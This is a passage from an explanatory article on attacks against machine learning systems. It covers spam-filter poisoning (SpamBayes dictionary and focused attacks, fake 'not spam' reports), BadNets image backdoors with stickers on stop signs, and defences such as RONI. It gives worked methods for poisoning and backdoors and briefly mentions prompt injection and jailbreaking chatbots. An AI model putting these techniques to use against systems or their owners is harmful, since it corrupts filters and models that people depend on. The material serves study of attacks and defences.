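# Two kinds of attack on machine learning systems: stopping them from working and making them work for the attacker

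## The machine learning pipeline and the two purposes of an attack

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from examples. Programmers write a procedure that learns from the examples and produces a model, a long list of numbers used to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate interference with these systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

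In a disruptive attack, the attacker wants to keep the system from working normally for its users. In a steering attack, the attacker wants the system to produce behaviour the attacker has chosen. A criminal group trying to get malicious software past a company's file scanner could use either kind. It could make the scanner so unreliable that the company switches it off, or it could leave the scanner working normally except that it misses the group's own files. The group's final aim is the same in both cases, so the distinction concerns only what the attacker wants from the scanner itself.

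### From collected files to a working scanner

The machine learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data, through training and storing a model, to running it on new inputs. For the scanner, collection means gathering many files, each labelled "malicious" or "clean". Some of these files may come from shared platforms where outsiders submit suspicious programs and anti-virus tools supply the labels. An attacker can therefore get files into the collection by submitting them, but does not control how the tools label them. *About AI Red Team* (Namiot and Zubareva, 2023), an article on the teams that companies employ to attack their own AI systems, mentions two situations that could give an attacker more control over the data. The company may have outsourced the labelling, or its developers may have downloaded a dataset that somebody had already altered.

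Training comes next. Software reduces each file to a list of numerical features, x, and pairs it with its label, y. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes the model as a function h with adjustable parameters θ, so that h(x) is the predicted label for x. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss over the training files. The company then checks the model's accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on files kept out of training. An attacker at this step would target the code. Namiot and Zubareva give the example of a tampered loss function in a standard software framework, which would affect every model that runs on that version of the framework.

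The company then stores the finished parameters in a file and copies the file to its servers. Anyone who can write to that file can change how the scanner behaves without altering any data. Some companies skip most of the training by downloading a model from somebody else, but the download may also contain hidden malicious code.

In daily use, a new file arrives, software extracts its features, the model computes a label, and the mail server blocks the file or lets it through. Papernot and colleagues describe the same steps for a car that reads road signs, where a camera takes a picture, software converts it to an array of numbers, the model assigns a probability to each type of sign, and the car brakes. Outsiders can reach the system most easily at this stage, because the scanner is meant to receive files from strangers. If the company periodically retrains the model on files received during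 use, outsiders also gain some influence over training.

### The definition and its extension

*Attacks on machine learning systems* (Ilyushin, Namiot and Chizhov, 2022) defines an attack as a special action on an element of the pipeline, taken either to achieve the behaviour the attacker wants or to prevent the system from working correctly. The elements are the training data, the model itself and the test data, which here means the data that the system meets in operation. Element and purpose are separate choices in this definition. If the definition is a good one, each element should allow both a disruptive attack and a steering attack, and one can check this case by case.

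They also explain why attacks are possible. The data that a system meets in operation differ from the data it learned from, so it can fail even without an attacker because what it learned does not extend to the new data. On this view, an attacker deliberately pushes the system into a region of data on which it was not trained. This explanation fits rather well when the attacker disguises a file, but less well when the attacker alters the training set. Papernot and colleagues cover both cases by saying that the attacker creates a mismatch between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use, and can do so by changing either one. Neither description applies well to an attacker who overwrites the stored parameters.

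A year later, Namiot (2023), in *Schemes of attacks on machine learning models*, widened the definition to include attacks on the model's code, with the same goals as before, and attacks in which the attacker modifies nothing. In these, the attacker sends many specially prepared queries to a working model and uses the answers to extract its logic or information about its training data. Namiot also pointed out that modified data are as legitimate in form as unmodified data, so defenders cannot recognise an attack unambiguously, and the model could have behaved incorrectly without one. Namiot and Zubareva conclude that no universal "antivirus" for such attacks exists. They think the main obstacle for attackers is the practical difficulty of getting access, for instance to the training set.

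### The two purposes as objectives

The notation of Papernot and colleagues, with a few additions, can express both purposes as quantities that an attacker tries to maximise.

Let a stand for whatever the attacker does, and A for the set of things the attacker is able to do, such as submitting up to 500 files to the shared platform. Let h(x; a) be the label that the scanner gives to file x after the attacker has done a, and h(x; 0) the label without any attack. D is the ordinary stream of files from all users, each with its true label y. L is the loss, and it is simplest here to let L be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. C(x; a) is the computing time that file x takes after the attack; energy or waiting time would do as well. Then define

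Err(a) = the average of L(h(x; a), y) over D

Cost(a) = the average of C(x; a) over D

With this choice of L, Err(a) is just the error rate. A disruptive attacker's problem is:

choose a in A to maximise Err(a), or to maximise Cost(a).

A steering attacker needs two more ingredients: an output t, which for the criminal group is the label "clean", and a set of inputs T, which is the group's own malicious files. Define

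Hit(a) = the probability that h(x; a) = t for an input x drawn from T

The steering attacker's problem is then:

choose a in A to maximise Hit(a), while keeping Err(a) ≤ Err(0) + δ.

Here Err(0) is the error rate before the attack and δ is a small margin. The condition keeps the scanner's error rate on everybody else's files close to normal. A steering attacker who tampers with the model has to work to meet this condition, because the company may test the model and notice a drop in accuracy. If the attacker only disguises their own files, the model doesn't change, so its error rate on other people's files stays the same.

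An attacker who wants to disrupt a model through its training data faces one optimisation problem nested inside another. Suppose a is a batch of harmful files that the attacker adds to the training set. The company will train on the combined set, so the parameters θ will be whatever minimises the loss on the honest files and a together. The attacker looks for the a that makes those parameters perform worst on ordinary files afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues call this a bilevel optimisation problem and cite attacks that solve versions of it for some standard kinds of model. The search can take a lot of computation, because judging a candidate batch may mean training a new model on it.

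Papernot and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kearns and Li that limits how much training data a disruptive attacker can corrupt before learning fails. For any learning algorithm to reach an error rate of e, the attacker must corrupt no more than a share e/(1 + e) of the training examples. For a scanner with a 5% error rate, that is 0.05/1.05, or a little under 4.8%. This is a worst-case limit, and cruder attackers need to corrupt much more. Papernot and colleagues also report experiments by Biggio and colleagues in which an attacker who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade a two-class model. Choosing the examples carefully lowered that by only about 10 percentage points.

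The two objectives can overlap. If the steering attacker's set T includes every input and the chosen output is always the wrong label, maximising Hit(a) is the same as maximising Err(a), and the condition on normal error must be dropped. Other goals fall between the two. Namiot lists lowering a model's fairness as a possible goal, and an attacker could do that by raising the error for one group of people but not for others.

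How an attack is classified also depends on where the system ends. Papernot and colleagues argue that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation and makes sense only for the system and its environment. They give the example of visual inputs that force a self-driving car to stop immediately. The attacker has made the vision model produce a chosen output, so the model is working for the attacker, but the owner is left with a car that won't drive. It seems best to say which system is meant before classifying the attack.

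### Two damaged scanners

Some invented figures show how different the results can look to the company. Suppose the untouched scanner labels 95% of ordinary files correctly. One attacker makes it inaccurate on files of all kinds. Another makes it miss malicious files that carry a certain mark, such as an unusual string of characters near the end of the file. The company tests each version on 10,000 ordinary files without the mark, then on 1,000 malicious files with it.

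| | Untouched scanner | After a disruptive attack | After a steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on 10,000 ordinary files | 9,500 (95%) | 6,000 (60%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Marked malicious files caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 600 | 0 |

The first row gives the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a model handles correctly. The second row gives the attack success rate, the share of all attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, which is 100% for the steering attacker. In the notation above, the disruptive attacker has raised Err from 0.05 to 0.40, and the steering attacker has raised Hit to 1 while leaving Err at 0.05.

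If half of the ordinary files are malicious, tossing a coin would classify 50% of them correctly, so a scanner at 60% is close to useless. The company will find this out quickly, because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in the performance figures that companies already monitor. Those figures are not much help in detecting the other scanner's blind spot. Even if 10 of the 10,000 files in a routine test were malicious files with the mark, the measured accuracy would fall only from 95% to about 94.9%, too small a drop to prompt an investigation. To find the blind spot, the company would have to test files with the mark, but it doesn't know what the mark is.

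Accuracy can also fail to reveal a disruptive attack when the attacker targets Cost instead of Err. If an attacker raises a scanner's average time per file from 20 milliseconds to two seconds, the labels may all be as good as before, but the scanner goes from handling 50 files a second to one every two seconds, and the company's mail backs up.

### NIST's four attacker objectives

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by which property of the system the attacker wants to violate. They use three objectives for predictive systems such as the scanner, and add a fourth for generative systems, which produce text, images or other content.

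An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that disrupts other users' or processes' timely and reliable access to the system. This is close to the disruptive purpose, and the word "timely" means it includes slowing the system down as well as making its output wrong. An integrity violation forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce output that serves the attacker, which is close to the steering purpose.

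Misuse enablement is the objective that applies only to generative systems. The attacker deliberately gets round technical restrictions that the owner has put on the system's use, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with something dangerous. This is a form of steering, since the attacker gets a particular output they want. Unlike the attacker in the scanner case, who harms the scanner's users, a person who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions is usually the user and is working against the owner or third parties.

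A privacy compromise is an unintended leak of restricted or proprietary information from the system, including its training data, its parameters (often called weights) or its architecture. It belongs under neither purpose, because neither objective function measures what the attacker learns. Suppose a competitor sends the scanner 50,000 files, records the labels, and uses them to train a copy. The scanner could label every file correctly and at the normal speed, so neither Err nor Cost need change. The competitor also has no target output t, because correct labels make the copy more accurate.

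Leaks and steering attacks often occur together. An attacker with a copy of the scanner can test disguises on it in private before sending a file to the real one. With generative systems, steering can instead cause the leak, as when an attacker steers an assistant into sending out a user's documents. NIST therefore lists some techniques under several objectives.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

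Poisoning means altering the training data or the model itself so that the resulting model misbehaves. It serves both purposes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all samples, while targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a small set of samples the attacker chooses.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or phrase the attacker has chosen. The mark in the example above is a trigger. The attacker usually has to act twice, first by teaching the model during training to respond to the trigger, and later by putting the trigger into an input.

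Evasion means altering an input to a deployed model, without changing the model, so that the model misjudges it. Papernot and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest change r to an input x such that h(x + r) = l, where l is an incorrect label and x + r is still a valid input. The attacker picks l in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one. This makes no difference for a scanner with two labels, but a road sign model has many, and an attacker who just wants a stop sign misread is somewhat nearer to the disruptive purpose than one who wants it read as a speed limit. It still seems right to call both steering, because the attacker chooses which inputs go wrong and other inputs are unaffected. One method that the survey describes altered an average of 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits and got the model to report the attacker's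 chosen digit 97% of the time.

### Kinds of access

What an attacker can do depends on which parts of the pipeline they can reach (the set A in the notation above). Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems. One of them, the label limit, is a restriction on control of the training files, and specifies whether the attacker also controls the labels. The attacker who submits files to the shared platform does not. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is in use. The table lists the remaining kinds of access, with attacks they describe for each.

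| Access | What it means for the attacker | Disruptive use | Steering use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserts or modifies some training examples | Poisoning that lowers accuracy in general | Targeted and backdoor poisoning |
| Model control | Changes the model's parameters | Poisoning of the model | Backdoors |
| Source code control | Changes the learning code or a library it uses | None listed | Backdoors |
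| Testing data control | Changes inputs to the deployed model | None listed | Evasion, and adding the trigger for a backdoor |
| Query access | Submits inputs and sees the outputs | Energy-latency attacks | Evasion by trial and error |
| Resource control | Changes material that a generative model reads | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

An energy-latency attack feeds a model inputs that make it use far more computation or time than usual. Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in material that a language model reads while serving someone else. Most kinds of access in the table work for both purposes. The two gaps under disruptive use probably reflect what researchers have studied more than what is possible, since an attacker who can rewrite the learning code could surely ruin the model.

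What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what access they have to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it, but may be able to send it queries. A gray-box attack is anything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attacks require strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case.

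Real attackers often need much less. Recent black-box methods for evasion typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a study that the NIST guide summarises, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any of the optimisation methods from the research literature.

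## Emails that retrain a spam filter: SpamBayes and Gmail

Many spam filters learn from the mail that their users receive, so anyone who can send an email may be able to add to the training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) used this to try two attacks on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The dictionary attack makes the filter useless for everybody's mail, and the focused attack makes it block one expected message. Chung and Mok had poisoned a system for generating worm signatures in a similar way in 2006.

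In the study's scenario, an organisation filters all its staff's mail with SpamBayes and retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on the mail it has received. The attacker can write any text in the body of an email but has little control over the headers. Every attack email enters the training set labelled "spam". This restriction is realistic because the attack emails really are spam, and a user who labels them correctly helps the attacker.

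### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is

P_S(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

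If u is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and v is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, dividing the numerator and denominator by N_S N_H simplifies the raw score to u/(u + v). A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate email gets 0.5.

A raw score based on one or two emails isn't worth much, so SpamBayes smooths it:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] P_S(w)

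Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word w, x is the score the filter gives a word that appears in none of them, and s sets the weight of x. As N(w) grows, f(w) approaches the raw score.

To score a whole email E, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines these n tokens with Fisher's method, a way of merging the results of independent significance tests:

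H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

S(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w)))

I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2

The sums run over the n tokens, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If most tokens have scores near 1, H is near 1 and S near 0, so I is near 1. If most have scores near 0, I is near 0. A mix of high and low scores puts I in between.

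By default, SpamBayes labels an email legitimate ("ham") if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Some mail programs move unsure emails to a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate email labelled unsure nearly as bad as one labelled spam, since the user either misses it or has to sort through the unsure mail.

### The dictionary attack

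In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain as many ordinary words as possible. In the basic version, the attacker includes all 98,568 words in the Aspell spell checker's English word list. After the filter trains on these emails as spam, it treats every word in the list as more typical of spam.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker adds 101 more, so that N_S rises to 5,101. The word "meeting" appears in 500 of the legitimate emails and 50 of the spam emails. Its raw score before the attack is 50/550, or about 0.09. Afterwards it is

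5,000 × 151 / (5,000 × 151 + 5,101 × 500) ≈ 0.23

so "meeting" still counts in favour of an email. The word "gasket" appears in only five legitimate emails and no spam. Its raw score goes from 0 to

5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 5) ≈ 0.95

and it now looks like a typical spam word.

The attack raises u, the share of spam that contains a word, by about two percentage points for both "meeting" and "gasket". This has little effect on "meeting", which is in 10% of legitimate emails, but two points is about twenty times the share of legitimate emails that contain "gasket". Any listed word found in fewer than about 2% of legitimate emails gets a raw score above 0.5. Most words in a language are at least that rare, and a typical work email contains several of them. SpamBayes also gives priority to tokens with scores far from 0.5, so in a long email it picks "gasket" before "meeting".

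Smoothing helps little because it has less effect on words that appear in many training emails, and the attack emails themselves raise that count. With illustrative values of s = 1 and x = 0.5, the smoothed score of "gasket" rises from 0.08 to 0.95.

With the same values, an email whose only significant tokens are four words like "meeting" scores 0.09 after the attack and still gets through. An email with two words like "meeting" and two like "gasket" scores 0.76, so the filter labels it unsure. Adding two more words like "gasket" raises the score to 0.94, and the filter labels the email spam. Before the attack, all three emails would have scored below 0.01.

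Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built largely from the mail of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and measured errors on emails kept out of training. Adding 101 attack emails made from the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell list is longer but did less damage. It lacks the slang and common misspellings that appear in real emails, and the two lists share only about 61,000 words.

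In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues repeated the attacks on smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails. The table gives the results when attack emails made up 1% of the training set. The last row shows a simulated attack that includes every possible token, which no real attacker could do.

| Attack | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Legitimate mail labelled unsure | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
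|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell word list | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The 1% is a share of the number of emails, and the attack emails are enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many tokens as the entire original training set. Since N_S(w) counts emails regardless of their length, one huge email counts in full against every word in it. A limit on email size would presumably force the attacker to send many more. Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adapt to checks on size or word distribution, but did not test this.

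### The focused attack

A company bidding for a contract might use the focused attack to keep the customer from seeing a rival's bid. It sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. When the filter retrains, the scores of those words go up, while the scores of other words hardly change. If the attack emails in the example above had left out "meeting", the word's raw score would have fallen only from 0.091 to 0.089, because a smaller share of the spam would have contained it.

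Nelson and colleagues show that this attack and the dictionary attack are solutions to the same optimisation problem. The attacker chooses an attack email to maximise the expected spam score of the next legitimate email after the filter has trained on the attack email, given the attacker's beliefs about which words the legitimate email will contain. Adding a word to the attack email doesn't change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the legitimate email's score, so an extra word can't hurt the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the legitimate email should therefore include every word, while one who knows it exactly can do equally well with only the words it contains.

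The two attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A dictionary attack might well block the rival's bid too, but it would also block much of the customer's other mail, and someone would investigate. An attacker who wants to steer the filter has to keep its ordinary errors low, and the shorter word list does this by leaving the rest of the mail alone.

The focused attack seems best described as steering, since the attacker picks both the email and the label it will get. Nelson and colleagues call both attacks violations of availability because both cause the filter to reject legitimate mail. That term is reasonable from the customer's point of view, since the customer loses an email either way.

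They tested the focused attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who used 300 attack emails and guessed 30% of the words in the target changed its label in 60% of cases. (300 emails is 6% of the inbox, but the paper gives 16%, which doesn't fit its own numbers.) With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the figure was 32%. Barreno and colleagues got much stronger results with attack emails making up only 1% of a smaller inbox. Guessing half the words left only 5.8% of the targets labelled legitimate, and guessing 90% left none. It isn't clear why the results differ so much, and both experiments were small (the second used 35 attacks), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

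A later experiment suggests that attack emails needn't be conspicuous. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to make Bogofilter, another filter that learns from words, mark messages from Helios as spam. Helios is an online voting system that emails voters their passwords. The researchers wrote 50 attack emails of 115 words each, alternating words from Helios's standard messages with words from typical spam. In some cases, fewer than 50 were enough to push genuine election emails over Bogofilter's 99% spam threshold, even after the filter had been trained on the full email collection.

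Jonker and colleagues assumed that the voter marks every attack email as spam. Bogofilter can also train automatically on its own decisions, and with this option on, the voter does not have to do anything. The researchers did not try the attack on Gmail because users share its filter, and the experiment might have blocked real election emails for other people.

### Disruption as a means to another end

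The dictionary attack initially makes a spammer's own emails less likely to reach anyone, because the poisoned filter in the table above catches 98% to 100% of spam, compared with 80% before. The spammer benefits only when users notice that legitimate mail is missing. They may then switch the filter off or start searching the junk folder regularly, and in both cases they see more spam.

Whether this attack counts as disruption or steering again depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It is disruptive if the system is only the filter, since the spammer wants the filter to stop being useful. If the system also includes the user, the attack looks more like steering, because the spammer wants a particular result, which is for the user to see an advertisement.

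The last step in the plan assumes that people will turn the filter off. Barreno and colleagues say that even a filter that wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate mail is unusable. That sounds right, but the experiments measured how the filter labelled emails, not how users responded. Someone running SpamBayes on their own computer may well turn it off, but an organisation's administrator might instead go back to last month's version of the filter. Turning the filter off would also let in every other spammer's emails, so an attacker would gain more by getting only their own emails past a working filter.

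The election attack also affects more than the mailbox, because a Helios voter who never receives the password can't vote, and Helios does not follow up on people who haven't voted. As Jonker and colleagues point out, an attacker could choose whose invitations disappear, for instance by poisoning the filter that a whole institute shares. Each affected voter loses service, but the attacker is trying to change the election result. An ordinary denial-of-service attack on the voting system would be much easier to notice, and the organisers could respond.

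### Rejecting harmful emails and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter without the email and another with it, then compares how well they classify a set of labelled emails. If the new email causes substantially more mistakes, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

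In the first trial, the defender trained the small filters on 20 emails, used them to classify 50, and averaged the results over five random samples. Adding a dictionary email to the training set reduced the number of legitimate emails labelled correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A simple cut-off between these figures caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. Barreno and colleagues later used larger samples and a cut-off based on the normal variation between emails, and again caught every dictionary email.

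RONI does much worse against the focused attack. This attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, so it may not change how the filter labels the emails in the test set. Barreno and colleagues found that RONI rejected 7% of attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. An attack email with more words overlaps more with other mail. The next table shows how often the filter still labeled the target correctly.

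| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled legitimate, no defence | Target labelled legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3% of harmless training emails, and the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly fell from 97% to 95%. Spam detection improved from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some of the rejected emails had been making the filter less accurate. Training took about 100 times as long with the unoptimised version tested. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new type of spam because they look unlike earlier spam, which would delay the filter in learning to catch it.

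On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested implementing RONI against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008) replied, in a message titled *interesting paper*, that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

The second defence leaves the attack emails in the training set and adjusts the thresholds. The idea is that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so the two may still be separable at a higher cut-off. The defender trains a filter on half of the data and scores the other half. For a possible threshold t, let A(t) be the number of spam emails that score below t, and B(t) the number of legitimate emails that score above it. The defender computes

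g(t) = A(t) / (A(t) + B(t))

and sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 or 0.10 and the upper one where g is 0.95 or 0.90.

After this adjustment the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack emails were only 1% of the inbox. Any threshold trades one kind of error for the other, and this was a poor trade. The worked example suggests a reason. The attack raises the scores of emails with rare words the most, so some legitimate emails probably end up with scores in the same range as spam, and no threshold can separate them.

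A third approach tries to isolate the attack emails within the model. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) describes a filter that represents spam as a mixture of two groups, each with its own word frequencies. In tests, nearly all of the randomly generated attack emails ended up in the second group, and the description of ordinary spam hardly changed. Accuracy stayed around 90% at attack strengths that ruined the standard filter. But those attack emails resembled one another much more than they resembled ordinary spam, and a handful of focused emails might not form such a distinct group.

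### False "not spam" reports

In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker could only add emails labelled spam. Webmail providers also let users report that an email is not spam, so an attacker with enough accounts can add emails labelled as legitimate, which makes it easier to get a filter to let spam through. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first gets the filter to accept "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" as legitimate. A filter that looks only at single words can't tell the two apart. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added an attack of this general type to the two on SpamBayes, and used the training data to get spam into the victim's inbox.

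Spammers have tried the same thing on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter's learned boundary between spam and legitimate email. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say how many reports each involved or whether any worked. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a shift in one part does not necessarily change what reaches the inbox.

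Other providers had faced the tactic years earlier. Microsoft (2010) alleged in a lawsuit against Boris Mizhen and others that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of Mizhen argued that users wanted the emails because so many had moved them out of their junk folders. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found in *Spam or ham* that spammers were using bots to cast "not spam" votes from hijacked accounts. In four months of data from a large webmail provider, their method identified 1.1 million accounts that might be involved, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

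Some later evidence comes from companies in the marketing industry, which have something to sell. Email "warm-up" services generate favourable signals about a sender. InboxAlly's *GMass Email Warm-Up Shutdown & The Best Alternatives* lists opening emails, replying to them and taking them out of spam among these signals. GMass, which makes email marketing software, says Google told it to shut down its warm-up system or lose access to the interface that connects its software to Gmail. Like the fake reports, artificial engagement gives a filter false information about which mail people want, though the services' customers may not think of themselves as attackers.

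Bursztein recommends three countermeasures. A provider can limit how much of the training data comes from any small group of users or internet addresses. It can run the old and newly trained filters on the same traffic and look for unexpected differences. It can also keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal emails that every new filter must classify correctly before release.

The first of these gets harder when the attacker controls a million accounts, since each needs to send only a few reports. The fixed test set applies the same principle as RONI to the whole retrained filter and probably has the same weakness. It should catch a broad loss of accuracy but could easily miss a change that helps only one spammer's next campaign.

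Attackers can also use false reports against legitimate senders. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He advises never penalising anyone based on user reports alone, and first checking whether the reports are authentic and whether other signals support them.

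## Altered training images: hidden triggers and general loss of accuracy

A word-counting spam filter keeps a separate score for each word, so an attacker can work out how one more email will change the scores. Most image classifiers are neural networks, where the effect of one more training example is much harder to predict. A neural network passes an image through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds the results, and a network may have millions of weights. Convolutional networks, a common kind for images, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture to pick out edges and other shapes.

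An attacker who can alter the training images can try to add a hidden trigger or to make the whole network inaccurate, but adding a trigger is much easier.

### How marked images train a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays another company to train a network. The customer specifies the layers, supplies the training images and receives the trained weights, but accepts the network only if it reaches a minimum accuracy on images the customer has kept back. A malicious trainer therefore wants the network to pass this test but mislabel any image that contains the trigger. The trainer never sees the test images, but can change anything about the training or even set weights by hand.

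The customer has fixed the network's layers, so the trainer can't add a separate part that detects the trigger and overrides the normal classification. The trainer must get the same behaviour from the weights alone. Gu and colleagues did this by changing the training data. They copied a random selection of the training images, added the trigger to each copy and gave the copies the labels they wanted. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together.

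Ordinary training on the altered images is enough to make the network respond to the trigger. Suppose the training set contains a handwritten 7 labeled "7" and a copy labeled "1" that has one bright pixel in the corner. The two images differ only in that pixel, so the network can fit both labels only by making its answer depend on the pixel.

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. A network trained on unaltered images got 99.5% of the digits right. Gu and colleagues then ran 90 attacks with the single pixel, one for each way of mislabelling one digit as another. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases rose slightly. In every attack, the network gave at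 least 99.91% of the images with the trigger the label the attacker had chosen. A more complicated attack trained the network to label each marked digit as the next one up, and it did so 99.44% of the time.

### Stop signs with a sticker

The second set of experiments used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a picture of a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The attacker wanted the network to classify any stop sign that had the sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

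| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Marked stop signs labelled as speed limits | not applicable | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues consider the overall clean accuracy close enough to pass a customer's test. But the second row shows that the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on ordinary speed-limit signs, which a customer who checked each class separately might well notice. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, though they tested only one.

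In another version, the network gave any sign with the yellow square a randomly chosen wrong label. It got only 1.3% of marked signs right, compared with 82.0% for the honestly trained network. This attack doesn't quite fit the definition of steering, because the attacker decides which signs the network will get wrong but isn't aiming for a particular output. It is probably best classified as disruption that the attacker can switch on with a sticker.

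### Retraining for Swedish signs

Developers often download a finished network and retrain part of it for a new task, which takes much less computation than training a new one. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this by retraining a backdoored network for US signs on unaltered photographs of Swedish signs, which have five classes. They kept the convolutional layers and trained the last three layers from scratch, as a typical user would.

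| Network for Swedish signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on marked signs |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Same, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. In the last convolutional layer of the US network, the researchers found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The user keeps this layer, so the same neurons still respond to the sticker and disturb the new layers above them. In the last two rows, the attacker multiplied the weights leading into these neurons before publishing the US network. The 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the version in which these weights were multiplied by 20.

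The surviving backdoor is less useful to an attacker who wanted a particular label. Gu and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the Swedish network had low accuracy on marked signs, whatever labels it gave them. The strengthened versions are also 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate on ordinary signs than the honestly trained network, so a user might reject them for that reason alone.

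### Choosing poison that makes a model worse

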